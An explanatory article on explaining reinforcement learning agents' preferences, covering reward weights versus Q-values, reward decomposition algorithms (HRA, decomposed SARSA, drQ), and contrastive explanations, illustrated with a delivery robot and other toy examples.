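# Explaining reinforcement learning agents' preferences to users

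## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to prefer something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and someone has to decide what earns it and how much. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Go, cool data centres, steer simulated cars and move rental bicycles between docking stations. Such an agent favours some outcomes over others, and the people who build it or are affected by it have reason to ask which ones and why. The agent comes with no explanation in words. Most modern systems have only a neural network that turns a description of the situation into numbers that determine the next action.

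Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make these agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's overall behaviour, one stretch of behaviour, or a single action. Questions about preference arise at each of these levels, and the word "preference" has more than one meaning.

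### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot is at the depot of an office building with a parcel. It can reach the recipient in two moves through the lobby or in four along a service corridor. The corridor is empty, but the lobby is busy, and the robot's second move there ends in a bump 30% of the time.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether it still has the parcel. An action is something the robot can do in that state. The designer, meaning the person who writes the reward, has chosen 20 for a delivery, −1 for every move (to save the battery) and −10 for bumping into someone. The robot's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and the return is all the reward it collects from start to finish. Most designers also apply a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they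 come. The Q-value of an action is then the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9 the two routes come out as follows.

- Lobby: −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 20 − 0.3 × 10) = 13.4
- Service corridor: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × (−1 + 20) = 11.1

So the robot goes through the lobby. But if γ is 1, which means no discounting, the lobby is worth 15 and the corridor 16, so the robot takes the corridor. The penalty for bumping into people is the same in both cases. A user who knew every number in the reward would still need to know γ to predict which way the robot goes.

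In practice the robot has to learn its Q-values, since it starts out knowing neither the building nor the odds of a bump. Q-learning, the best-known method, corrects an estimate a little after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q-value in the next state − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot currently values the lobby route at 10, enters the lobby, receives −1, and estimates the rest of the trip at 16. The move implies a value of −1 + 0.9 × 16 = 13.4, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 10 to 10.34. After enough trips it settles near 13.4. The learned value is therefore a prediction and can be wrong. A robot that learned only over the holidays, when the lobby was empty, would value the route at 16.1 and keep using that estimate in January.

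### Three things called a preference

When people say that this robot prefers something, they may mean the weights in its reward function, which penalizes one bump as much as ten moves. They may mean the future reward it predicts, which is 13.4 for one option and 11.1 for another. Or they may mean its behavior of driving through a crowd every morning. Someone who saw only that behavior would probably conclude, wrongly, that its reward function includes nothing about people.

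The three can differ much more than that. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats pills in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The agent received a reward of 1 for a normal pill and 5 for a power pill. A power pill also turned the ghosts blue for a while, and the agent could then eat them for successive rewards of 20, 40, 80 and 160. Dying carried a penalty of 10. The agent trained on these rewards, with no extra weighting, concentrated on normal pills, which had the smallest reward, because the maze holds so many of them. Power pills came second and ghosts last, the reverse of the order the reward list would suggest.

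Septon and colleagues multiplied the ghost rewards by 10 and the pill rewards by 0.1 to obtain an agent that did put ghosts first. With those weights, the first ghost is worth 200, which is 2,000 times as much as a normal pill at 0.1. Even so, the agent predicted only slightly more future reward from ghosts than from normal pills. It predicted the least from power pills, although each is worth five times as much as a normal pill. The weights set the reward for a single event, but the prediction also depends on how many such events the agent can expect, how soon they will come, and how likely the agent is to achieve them.

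For this reason the researchers determined the agents' preferences by watching several full games and inspecting the Q-values, rather than from the reward table. They then asked participants which of two things each Pacman "cares about more". The instructions listed the game's points, from 10 for a pill to 1,600 for a fourth ghost, and a participant who answered from that list would have got the unweighted agent's preferences backwards. Anyone who writes such a question, or uses the answers to judge an explanation, has to decide beforehand which kind of preference counts as the right answer.

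Specialists make this mistake too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Most participants (83%) wrote the reward by rating how good each condition was in itself. Only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This ranks the conditions sensibly, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the agent then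 receives 0.3 at every step without having to walk to the food.

### Why one Q-value is not a reason

Of the three, the Q-value looks like the best candidate for an explanation. It combines the weights and the consequences, and it determines the choice in an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value. It also measures how strong the preference is. The Q-value of the robot's lobby route is 2.3 higher than that of the next-best route, slightly more than the penalty for two moves.

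A second robot shows what the Q-values leave out. Its designer gave it no penalty for bumping into people, but it loses 3 whenever it crosses the lobby because its wheels mark the floor. Its Q-value for the lobby is −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 20 − 3) = 13.4, and its Q-value for the corridor is 11.1. These match the first robot's values, so both robots make the same choice at the depot. If the lobby fills up until six crossings in ten end in a bump, the first robot's value for the lobby drops to 10.7 once it has learned the new odds, and it switches to the corridor. The second keeps crossing the lobby, since its reward doesn't depend on whether it bumps into people. A building manager who had seen only "13.4 against 11.1" could not have told the two robots apart.

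Septon and colleagues note that an ordinary Q-value combines all of an action's expected gains and losses into one number. The individual gains and losses cannot be recovered from that number, because many different combinations add up to the same total. One remedy is to split the reward into named categories before training and have the agent learn a separate prediction for each.

### Hand-written and learned rewards

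How much a user can learn from the reward itself depends on where it came from. In the simplest case a designer writes it down as a short formula. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, use one for an agent that moves bicycles among five docking stations in a simulated version of New York's bike-share system:

reward = −100 × bike shortage − 0.01 × number of bikes moved

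The trade-off is easy to see here. One unit of shortage carries the same penalty as moving ten thousand bicycles, so the effort of moving them hardly matters.

Rewards for driving are longer, with weighted terms for things such as progress, speed, collisions and lane changes, and they are somewhat less readable than they look. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published driving rewards to compute the returns of two drives, one in which the car goes well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven ranked the crash above staying parked. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this happens with a toy case. The car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for the crash, which leaves 3, while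 the parked car gets 0.

A large penalty doesn't guarantee cautious behavior either. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which is the order most people would choose. Yet a car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. With these values, driving has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. A user who is told only that a crash returns −50 can't work out how much risk the agent will accept, so the agent sounds cautious.

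For many tasks nobody can write the formula at all. What makes an answer helpful, or a robot's manner considerate, resists being put into terms and weights, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method of his title to areas where designing a reward by hand is hard. Designers there fit a learned reward to human judgements. A common way is to show people two short stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and adjust a reward function until it gives the favoured stretch the higher score. The fit rests on an assumption about what people were judging. The usual one is that they compare the sum of rewards along each stretch; *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* finds this flawed and proposes that they respond to how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. (The preferences in these titles are those of the people giving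 feedback, and an agent trained on them may acquire others.)

A learned reward may still be a list of weights if the designer fixed the reward features in advance. A reward feature is a measured property, such as distance to the nearest person. When the reward is a neural network, there is no such list to read. This is the normal case for language models, where the network scores a whole answer and is called a reward model. Knox remarks that such a score is not a reward function in the ordinary sense. The usual set-up treats the answer as a single action with nothing after it, so there is hardly any future reward to predict, and the puzzle about the pills largely disappears. But it becomes harder to tell what the score depends on.

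### Stating the reward or showing the behaviour

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes two ways to explain an agent's preferences. Feature-space explanations state the features of the reward and their weights, while policy-space explanations show what the agent does under that reward. For the delivery robot, a feature-space explanation would be a card reading "delivery 20, move −1, bump −10", and a policy-space explanation would be a few recordings of the robot at the depot on quiet and busy days.

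The card is exact and short, and it covers situations that nobody has recorded, but readers must do all the arithmetic themselves. People can manage this in small enough tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, picked the right behaviour from three videos 91% of the time when shown a table of rewards. Those tasks had half a dozen facts to track and involved no chance. In Ms. Pacman, where the maze is full of pills, the table misleads readers.

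The numbers on the card can also mislead a user who assumes that only the gaps between them matter. As Knox notes in the slides, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, so "bump −10" is meaningful only in relation to the other entries. But adding the same amount to every step can change the best policies when trips vary in length. If the robot gets 5 extra per move, each move earns 4, and circling an empty corridor forever is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40, compared with 22.9 for delivering the parcel through the lobby.

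Recordings have the opposite strengths. They reflect the consequences, the discounting and the agent's mistakes, even if the viewer knows of none of them. But different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The robot that avoids people and the one that protects the floor look identical on an ordinary day, and a viewer can tell them apart only in a recording from a crowded day. What viewers learn therefore depends heavily on who chooses the recordings.

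There is some evidence that the two kinds of understanding are distinct. In a doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components. One was whether the person had the features and weights right, and the other was whether the behaviour the person expected matched the agent's. If this result holds elsewhere, an explanation can succeed at conveying one kind of understanding and fail at the other, and a test of only one kind will not show this.

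### Who the explanation is for

Which of these a user needs depends on what the user has to do next. Developers have to verify and debug the agent. If a delivery robot keeps bumping into people, its developer must find out whether the penalty is too small, the predicted number of bumps is too low, or the discounting is too steep, because each fault needs a different fix. The developer therefore needs to see the weights and predictions as well as the behaviour, preferably in a case where they conflict.

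An operator, such as the building manager, usually cannot change the reward and may never see it. The manager decides whether to run the robot during a conference, when to take over, and which route to close. These decisions are easier if the manager can predict what the robot will choose in new conditions and understands why well enough to know when the prediction no longer holds.

Some laypeople are users in the full sense, like the recipient who wonders why the parcel took the long way round, while others only share the lobby with the robot. Neither group can be expected to know what a Q-value is, but the idea is easy enough to explain. Septon and colleagues told their participants that Pacman tries to predict its future total score, counting the points for the present action and all later ones, and used a quiz to check that they understood. Gajcin and colleagues hold that non-experts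 need high-level explanations they can act on, and that most existing methods serve developers instead. In an earlier survey, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) are cautiously optimistic about reward-based explanations for laypeople, but add that these explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them. For example, telling the recipient that the corridor scored higher because of the bump penalty explains the parcel's route, but not how to get the next parcel sooner.

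## Splitting the reward into categories and predicting each one

Reward code usually computes several terms and adds them up just before passing one number to the agent. The delivery robot's designer wrote three terms, for deliveries, moves and bumps. To split the reward, the designer removes the addition, so that the code returns a list with one entry per term. Each entry is a reward category. The agent then learns one Q-function per category instead of a single one for the total, and each prediction is a category value. At the depot, with γ at 0.9, the robot's predictions look like this:

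| Route | Delivery | Moves | Bumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 18.00 | −1.90 | −2.70 | 13.40 |
| Corridor | 14.58 | −3.44 | 0.00 | 11.14 |

The robot that loses 3 for marking the floor would show −2.70 under "floor" and nothing under "bumps". These rows let a building manager tell the two robots apart, which their totals did not.

The rows add up because of a simple property of expected values. The return is a sum of rewards, each reward is a sum of categories, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Writing Q_c for the Q-function of category c, this gives

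Q(s, a) = sum over all categories c of Q_c(s, a)

The equation holds only if the predictions for every category use the same discount factor and the same policy. The second condition is easy to break, and doing so causes most of the problems with this technique.

The categories must add up to the reward, but each one can be a complicated function of the situation, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A reward that multiplies its terms is harder to split, because a product has no natural division into parts that add up to it. The driving agent's reward in *DriveZero* (2026) includes such a product, and a fixed rule divides it into shares that add up to the original number. A different rule would have given the same drive different category values, even with the same total.

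Splitting the reward can require only a very small change to the code. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid in which an agent gathers fruit and may be struck by lightning. The reward code labels a reward of 2 with the fruit's location and a reward of −1 with "Lightning Strike". There are eight fruit locations, which makes nine categories. In the training program, a loop over the labelled rewards replaces the line that passed on a single number.

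If existing code returns only the total reward, someone has to separate it into terms. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this. The model reads the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the function to return them separately. Another instance of the model checks the new code, and if the code fails, a third writes instructions for repairing it. The designer should still read the result, because the language model chose the categories.

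### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers split rewards long before anyone wanted to show the parts to a user. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds a complex agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. Every subagent sends its Q-values for the available actions to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. One advantage is that a subagent can sometimes manage with a much smaller description of the situation than the whole task requires. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole reaches the best policy if the subagents learn with a method called SARSA, but not if each uses ordinary Q-learning on its own reward.

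van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, took up the idea to make learning faster. Their test was a grid with fruit in five of ten possible places. The value of one piece of fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there, and a network learns this more easily than the value of the whole board. They gave each location its own category, and the agent clearly outperformed a standard one with the same network. On Ms. Pacman their method scored above human level.

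Erwig and colleagues applied the technique to explanation, treating each subagent as a category and using Russell and Zimdars's SARSA-style algorithm. The following year, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues examined whether the category values that such algorithms learn are correct. This question matters when the values are shown to a user, but someone who only wants a high score can ignore it because an agent may act well on inaccurate values.

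### Three rules for learning category values

The three algorithms that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare all use the same update. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r_c in category c and arrives in state s′, it corrects its estimate:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α × (r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a))

This is the Q-learning update from the delivery robot example, applied to one category. The algorithms differ only in which next action a′ they use.

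- **Hybrid reward architecture (HRA):** a′ is the action with the highest Q_c(s′, a′), so each category assumes its own favourite.
- **Decomposed SARSA:** a′ is the action the agent really takes next, even if it is a random one.
- **Decomposed Q-learning (drQ):** a′ is the action with the highest sum of Q_c(s′, a′) over all categories, and every category uses it.

For example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. Exit L gives a reward of 10 in category A, exit R gives 10 in category B, and exit M gives 6 in each. Taking any exit ends the episode. The agent can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves it at the junction. With γ = 0.9, the values converge as follows.

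| Action | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit L | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Exit R | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Exit M | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Waiting, under HRA | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Waiting, under drQ | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

HRA calculates the value of waiting for category A as if the agent will then leave by L, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. For category B, it calculates the value as if the agent will leave by R, which also gives 9. The agent can't leave by both exits, but the sum of 18 is more than the 12 it would get at M, so it waits. It is then at the same junction with the same values, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything, even though HRA predicts 9 of A and 9 of B. drQ calculates both categories as if the agent will leave by M, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the agent takes M at once for 12.

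HRA goes wrong because it finds the maximum for each category and then adds the maxima, whereas the agent has to add the categories' values first and then choose one action. The sum of the separate maxima is never lower than the maximum of the sum, and it is higher whenever no single action is best for every category. HRA therefore overrates the situations in which the agent faces a trade-off, which are the ones a user is most likely to ask about.

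Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the junction without the compromise exit and called such a state an attractor. With two equal goals, the agent waits forever once γ is above 0.5. (Exit M raises the threshold to 0.6 here, since waiting is worth 20γ and M is worth 12.) They compared the agent to Buridan's ass, philosophy's donkey that cannot decide between food and water. They noted that a coin toss would free the donkey, whose options are equally good, but not the HRA agent, which rates waiting above every exit.

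Attractors also occur in ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent stands next to a wall, with three pieces of fruit at equal distances in the other directions. A step towards one takes it further from the other two. Laroche and colleagues calculate that under HRA's rule, walking into the wall has a value of 3γ² and walking towards a fruit has a value of γ + 2γ³. When γ is 0.9, these values are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. In their maze game Pac-Boy, which has about 37 pieces of fruit and two ghosts, an agent trained with the same rule and γ went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

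With γ at 0.4, the same rule produced one of the best players in the experiment. Distant fruit counts for so little at this setting that the agent heads for the nearest fruit, which works well in this game. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because the noise hid the faint signals from distant fruit.

### Phantom gold in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate every correct category value exactly. The categories are cliffs, gold, monster and treasure. The reward is −10 for falling off a cliff, 10 for gold bars, 1 for the upper of two treasure chests and 15 for the lower one. The monster's reward is −2 in the map's caption but −20 in the text, so anyone who rebuilds the experiment has to choose one, and the monster's category value will depend on that choice. A cliff, a monster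 or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy walks around and along the cliffs to the lower treasure and avoids the monster.

The researchers trained each agent five times, using a small network for each category, and measured how far its category values were from the true values of the policy it was following. For drQ and decomposed SARSA, the error fell almost to zero, and both agents found the best route. HRA's error stayed large, and the agent failed at the task.

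The reason can be seen in the cell directly below the treasure, where the agent only needs to go up. The HRA agent keeps moving right into the wall until time runs out. Its values for treasure are about the same as those of the other agents, but it also expects gold from every action except going up, because going up ends the episode, while an agent that bumps into the wall could still walk to the gold. The gold values are calculated as if the agent will walk to the gold, and the treasure values as if it will step up to the treasure, but it does neither. Bumping into the wall plays the same role here as waiting at the junction. With the discount of 0.99 used here, postponing a treasure of 15 by one step lowers its value by only 0.15, so even a slight expectation of gold is enough to keep the agent at the wall.

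A user who saw these category values would conclude that the agent was trying to get the gold. The values accurately reflect how the agent chooses, since it acts on their sum and the gold determines the choice, but they wrongly predict what it will collect. HRA values can therefore help a developer find out why an agent is stuck, as they did here, but they mislead an operator who wants to know what will happen next.

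The same reservation applies to some of the evidence on whether users benefit from seeing category values. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA's rule, so a ghost value in their Ms. Pacman charts estimates what a player would earn from ghosts if it acted only to maximize that reward, while the Pacman users see on the screen also has to eat pills. They checked that splitting the reward did not slow learning in their driving task, but comparable scores are weak evidence that the separate values are right.

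Category values can add up to a valid Q-value without predicting the agent's future rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version of HRA that calculates every category's values as if all later actions were random. Because the categories share the same policy, their values add up exactly to the Q-values of an agent that moves at random. This version did better than standard HRA on the fruit task. But the agent that uses these values doesn't move at random, so they don't forecast what it will receive. For a forecast, all the category values must be based on the policy that the user will see in action.

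### Exploration mistakes in decomposed SARSA

SARSA is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. While learning, an agent has to try actions that look inferior, and it commonly does this by picking a random action in a small share of cases, written ε. Decomposed SARSA includes the effect of future random actions in its predictions. At the junction, an agent that acts randomly one time in ten would value waiting at about 10.7 instead of 10.8, a difference that hardly matters.

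The effect of random actions on the category values matters more when one of the possible mistakes carries a large penalty. Suppose the junction also has a trapdoor with a penalty of 100, counted in its own category. With five actions and ε at 0.1, the agent falls through it on 2% of its turns during training. The value for waiting in the trapdoor category is then about −1.8. Designers normally switch the random actions off after training, so the agent no longer falls through the trapdoor, but its chart still includes the −1.8.

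*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case of this. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack something every turn, with six reward categories for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts and towns or cities. After 30,000 games, it seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet the values it predicted for damage to friends were often strongly negative even when it attacked enemies. The researchers called this paranoia and traced it to the learning algorithm, SARSA, because the agent had learned from games in which it sometimes attacked its friends at random.

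Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why reducing ε is not enough. To compare the chosen action with a rejected one, a user needs accurate values for both. The agent gets accurate values for rejected actions only by trying them often enough, and a very small ε prevents that. drQ avoids this problem because it calculates each update as if the agent will take the best joint action afterwards, however much the agent explores.

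### What drQ guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents, and state a convergence theorem for it. The theorem covers an agent that keeps a table with one estimate for each combination of category, state and action. With probability 1, every estimate converges to the reward that the best policy will collect in that category, provided that the agent updates each state and action infinitely often and its learning rate shrinks so that the rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. These are the usual conditions for ordinary Q-learning.

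Half of the theorem follows from adding up the updates. If a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state, then

sum over c of (r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺)) = r + γ × best total Q-value in s′

The right-hand side is what ordinary Q-learning uses. Given the same experience, a drQ agent with a table therefore learns the same totals and makes the same choices as an agent without categories, so the explanation does not reduce performance. Laroche and colleagues gave a short proof of this equivalence in the first version of their paper.

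Proving the other half, that each category also gets the right share, is harder. Proofs for Q-learning rely on each round of updates bringing any two sets of estimates closer together. The category updates lack this property early on, because the best joint action keeps changing, which changes the target. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that the property holds after a finite number of updates, and that the estimates then approach the correct category values. They leave the full proof to a longer version of the paper.

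When actions tie, the explanation can depend on how the software breaks the tie, even though the total is right. If exit M at the junction is closed, L and R both have a total of 10, and waiting has a total of 9. The category values for waiting are 9 and 0 if the agent would then leave by L, and 0 and 9 if it would leave by R. If the agent keeps switching between the two exits, the values may fall anywhere in between. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related problem in agents that learn a vector of values for several objectives. Changes in the best action during learning disturbed the vectors so much that some agents learned the wrong policy. With a gap of only 0.0001 between the options, almost all of the agents learned the right one.

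The guarantee also requires the learner for each category to receive the full state. Many designers give each learner only the part it seems to need, because this speeds up learning. In Pac-Boy, the learner for a piece of fruit doesn't receive the ghosts' positions, so it can't predict when the agent will turn back to avoid one. Laroche and colleagues, who use the same rule as drQ under the name "empathic", prove that it finds the best policy if every learner gets the full state, and show that the proof fails otherwise. Their agent still played almost perfectly when learners got only part of the state, although it had trouble finishing the last pieces of fruit.

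Most agents use neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The network version of drQ follows the same rule, and the categories can share the network's first layers. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) presents HRA's formula alongside that of another method, RD², which, like drQ, picks the next action by the sum. So a designer may already be using the right rule under a different name, and can check by reading the line of code that selects a′.

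Category values can also reveal errors in the networks. A penalty can never bring in positive reward, so a positive value in a penalty category must be an error. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large errors of this kind in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent steers a spacecraft to the ground. Their HRA agent predicted a substantial gain from the penalty for high speed, an error nobody would have noticed in a single Q-value. It arose because the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights, had pushed some values slightly above zero early in training, and later updates built on these values and magnified the error.

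### Agents that steer instead of choosing from a list

The rules so far assume that the agent can compare a handful of actions and pick the best. A car's steering angle can take any value in a range, so many systems for such tasks use an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, chooses the action, while another, the critic, predicts the reward that will follow, and training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. MacGlashan and colleagues, at Sony AI, give a recipe for adding categories to such methods:

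1. Give the critic one output per category instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the method's usual update, using only that category's reward.
3. Add the outputs up, with weights if there are any, before using them to improve the actor.

The actor supplies the next action for every update, so the predictions for all categories use the same action and the problem at the junction does not arise. The researchers applied this approach to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. This bonus becomes its own category and counts toward the sum, so a designer who shows the category values to laypeople will have to explain it or tell them that the values shown are incomplete.

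SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimates. The plain version of the method applied this rule to each category separately, which is one reason it performed clearly worse than SAC. Suppose that one critic predicts 8 and 2 for two categories, a total of 10, and the other predicts 5 and 6, a total of 11. Taking the lower value in each category gives 5 and 2, a total of 7, which neither critic predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues instead keep all the values from the critic with the lower total, here 8 and 2.

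The other reason was that the categories share a network, so an adjustment that improves one prediction can worsen another. Conflict-averse gradient descent searches for adjustments that help the category doing worst. With both repairs, the agent slightly outperformed SAC on average over eight simulated tasks, though its results varied more. It did much better than SAC on a two-legged robot walking an obstacle course. Without the second repair, training on a four-legged robot went badly wrong and produced large prediction errors. Splitting the reward can therefore cause almost no loss in performance, but a designer should not assume that it will. The surest way to check is to train the agent once with categories and once without.

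### Size and influence

A large category value need not have much to do with what the agent does. If every route through the building charged the delivery robot 5 for using a door, the door category would be −5 or so everywhere, and the robot would choose exactly as before. When there are only a few actions, a user can discover this by comparing them category by category. With a continuous range of actions there is no short list to compare, so MacGlashan and colleagues define a measure they call influence:

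influence of category i = λ × ‖slope of Q − slope of Q without category i‖

The slope is the direction and rate at which the total rises as the action changes, and λ is the size of the actor's step along it. Influence measures how much the next adjustment to the action would change if the category were removed. Dividing a category's influence by the sum over all categories gives its share of the total influence.

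On the obstacle course, the category for moving forward had the largest share for most of one run, and the penalty for falling overtook it at only two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit. At the second, it stood still in front of an obstacle it couldn't pass, since standing loses less reward than falling. Early in training, the fall penalty had the larger share, and in many episodes the robot neither moved nor predicted that it would. The order reversed as the robot improved, but the researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging attempts to walk. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, which made the robots walk further and learn faster.

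Category values also exposed a gap in what an agent could observe. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for a safe landing stopped changing after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's input doesn't change during that time, so the agent could not tell how close the reward was. Adding an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving largely fixed the prediction.

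The category values describe only the agent's current policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues warn, so they can't always answer "what if" questions about different weights. The weights can be changed after training, and doubling the bump penalty turns the robot's −2.70 into −5.40 and lowers the lobby's total to 10.70, below the corridor's 11.14. That answer is right here because the robot has no further choices to make after the depot. If it did, retraining with the doubled penalty might lead it to cross the lobby more slowly or wait for a quiet moment, and the old values don't account for such changes.

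### Agents that somebody has already trained

Often an agent has already been trained when someone asks for an explanation, and its category values can't be worked out from its Q-values afterwards. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) similarly proves that the future states an agent expects can't be recovered from a finished Q-function, and proposes learning them alongside the Q-function.

Researchers can still observe a finished policy and predict its rewards by category. Kim and colleagues run the policy forward in a simulator from the current situation and record the reward in each category at each moment. This shows when the reward arrives and needs no retraining, but it requires a simulator. As an alternative, *CrystalBox* (2023) describes a separate network that learns to predict the future reward in each category without changing the controller.

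Such predictions may be more accurate than the agent's own, which can be a drawback. The delivery robot that learned only over the holidays values the lobby at 16.1 because it expects no bumps. A simulator with January's crowds would show −2.70 for bumps. That figure is useful to the building manager, who wants to know what will happen. But a developer trying to understand why the robot still chooses the lobby needs to see that it mistakenly expects no bumps, and only category values that the robot had learned itself would show this.

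### Categories in current robots and cars

Engineers now split rewards in systems that have little to do with explanation. *DriveZero* splits its reward into eight channels to train its critic and diagnose faults. The channels add up exactly to the original reward, so the agent's training objective stays the same. Like many current systems, *DriveZero* uses a method called PPO, and its critic estimates how good a situation is without rating each possible action. The critic can show that a collision is becoming more likely, but it gives no prediction for a turn that the agent did not choose.

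Some of these splits would mean nothing to a user. One algorithm discussed in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps gains and losses apart because it takes logarithms of the values, which it can't do for negative numbers. Other splits are easy to understand. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) splits a robot arm's reward into one category for its task and another for its grip, and combines the two predictions with weights.

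The method in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) ranks the reward categories by priority. When two categories push the policy in opposing directions during training, it removes the part of the lower-priority update that conflicts with the higher-priority one. The resulting agent doesn't simply maximize the total reward, so a chart of its category values needs to show their order of priority too.

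## Explaining one choice by comparing categories

A user who asks why the robot took the lobby usually has an alternative in mind, such as the service corridor. The lobby's category values alone don't answer that question, because some of them may be the same on every route. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore subtract one action's category values from the other's and call the resulting list a reward difference explanation. For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the entry for category c is

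Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

For the lobby compared with the corridor, the entries are +3.42 for delivery, +1.54 for moves and −2.70 for bumps. They add up to 2.26, the difference between the two Q-values. The robot prefers the lobby because delivering the parcel sooner and using less battery together outweigh the bumps.

A list of three entries fits into a sentence, but the reward for an agent that played the computer game Dota 2 had more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues worried that a chart with so many bars would overwhelm a reader, so they proposed a shorter list, the minimal sufficient explanation. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of methods for radio networks, still presents both the full list and the shorter one as tools for comparing two actions.

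### Finding the smallest sufficient set

Suppose a self-driving shuttle prefers the main street (action 1) to a back street (action 2), with these differences:

| Punctuality | Battery | Comfort | Distance to pedestrians | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +3 | +1 | −5 | −2 | +3 |

The minimal sufficient explanation has two parts. The critical advantages are the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds d, the total disadvantage:

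d = sum of |Δ_c| over all categories with Δ_c < 0

critical advantages = smallest set M with (sum of Δ_c over M) > d

The critical disadvantages show why the agent needs every one of those advantages. Their definition uses v, the sum of the critical advantages without the smallest one:

critical disadvantages = smallest set M with (sum of −Δ_c over M) > v

A greedy procedure, which always takes the largest remaining item, finds both sets:

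1. Add up the disadvantages. Here d = 5 + 2 = 7.
2. Add advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. Punctuality gives 6, which is too little, and battery raises the sum to 9. Comfort stays out.
3. Subtract the smallest critical advantage. Here v = 9 − 3 = 6.
4. Add disadvantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds v. Distance to pedestrians gives 5, and noise raises the sum to 7.

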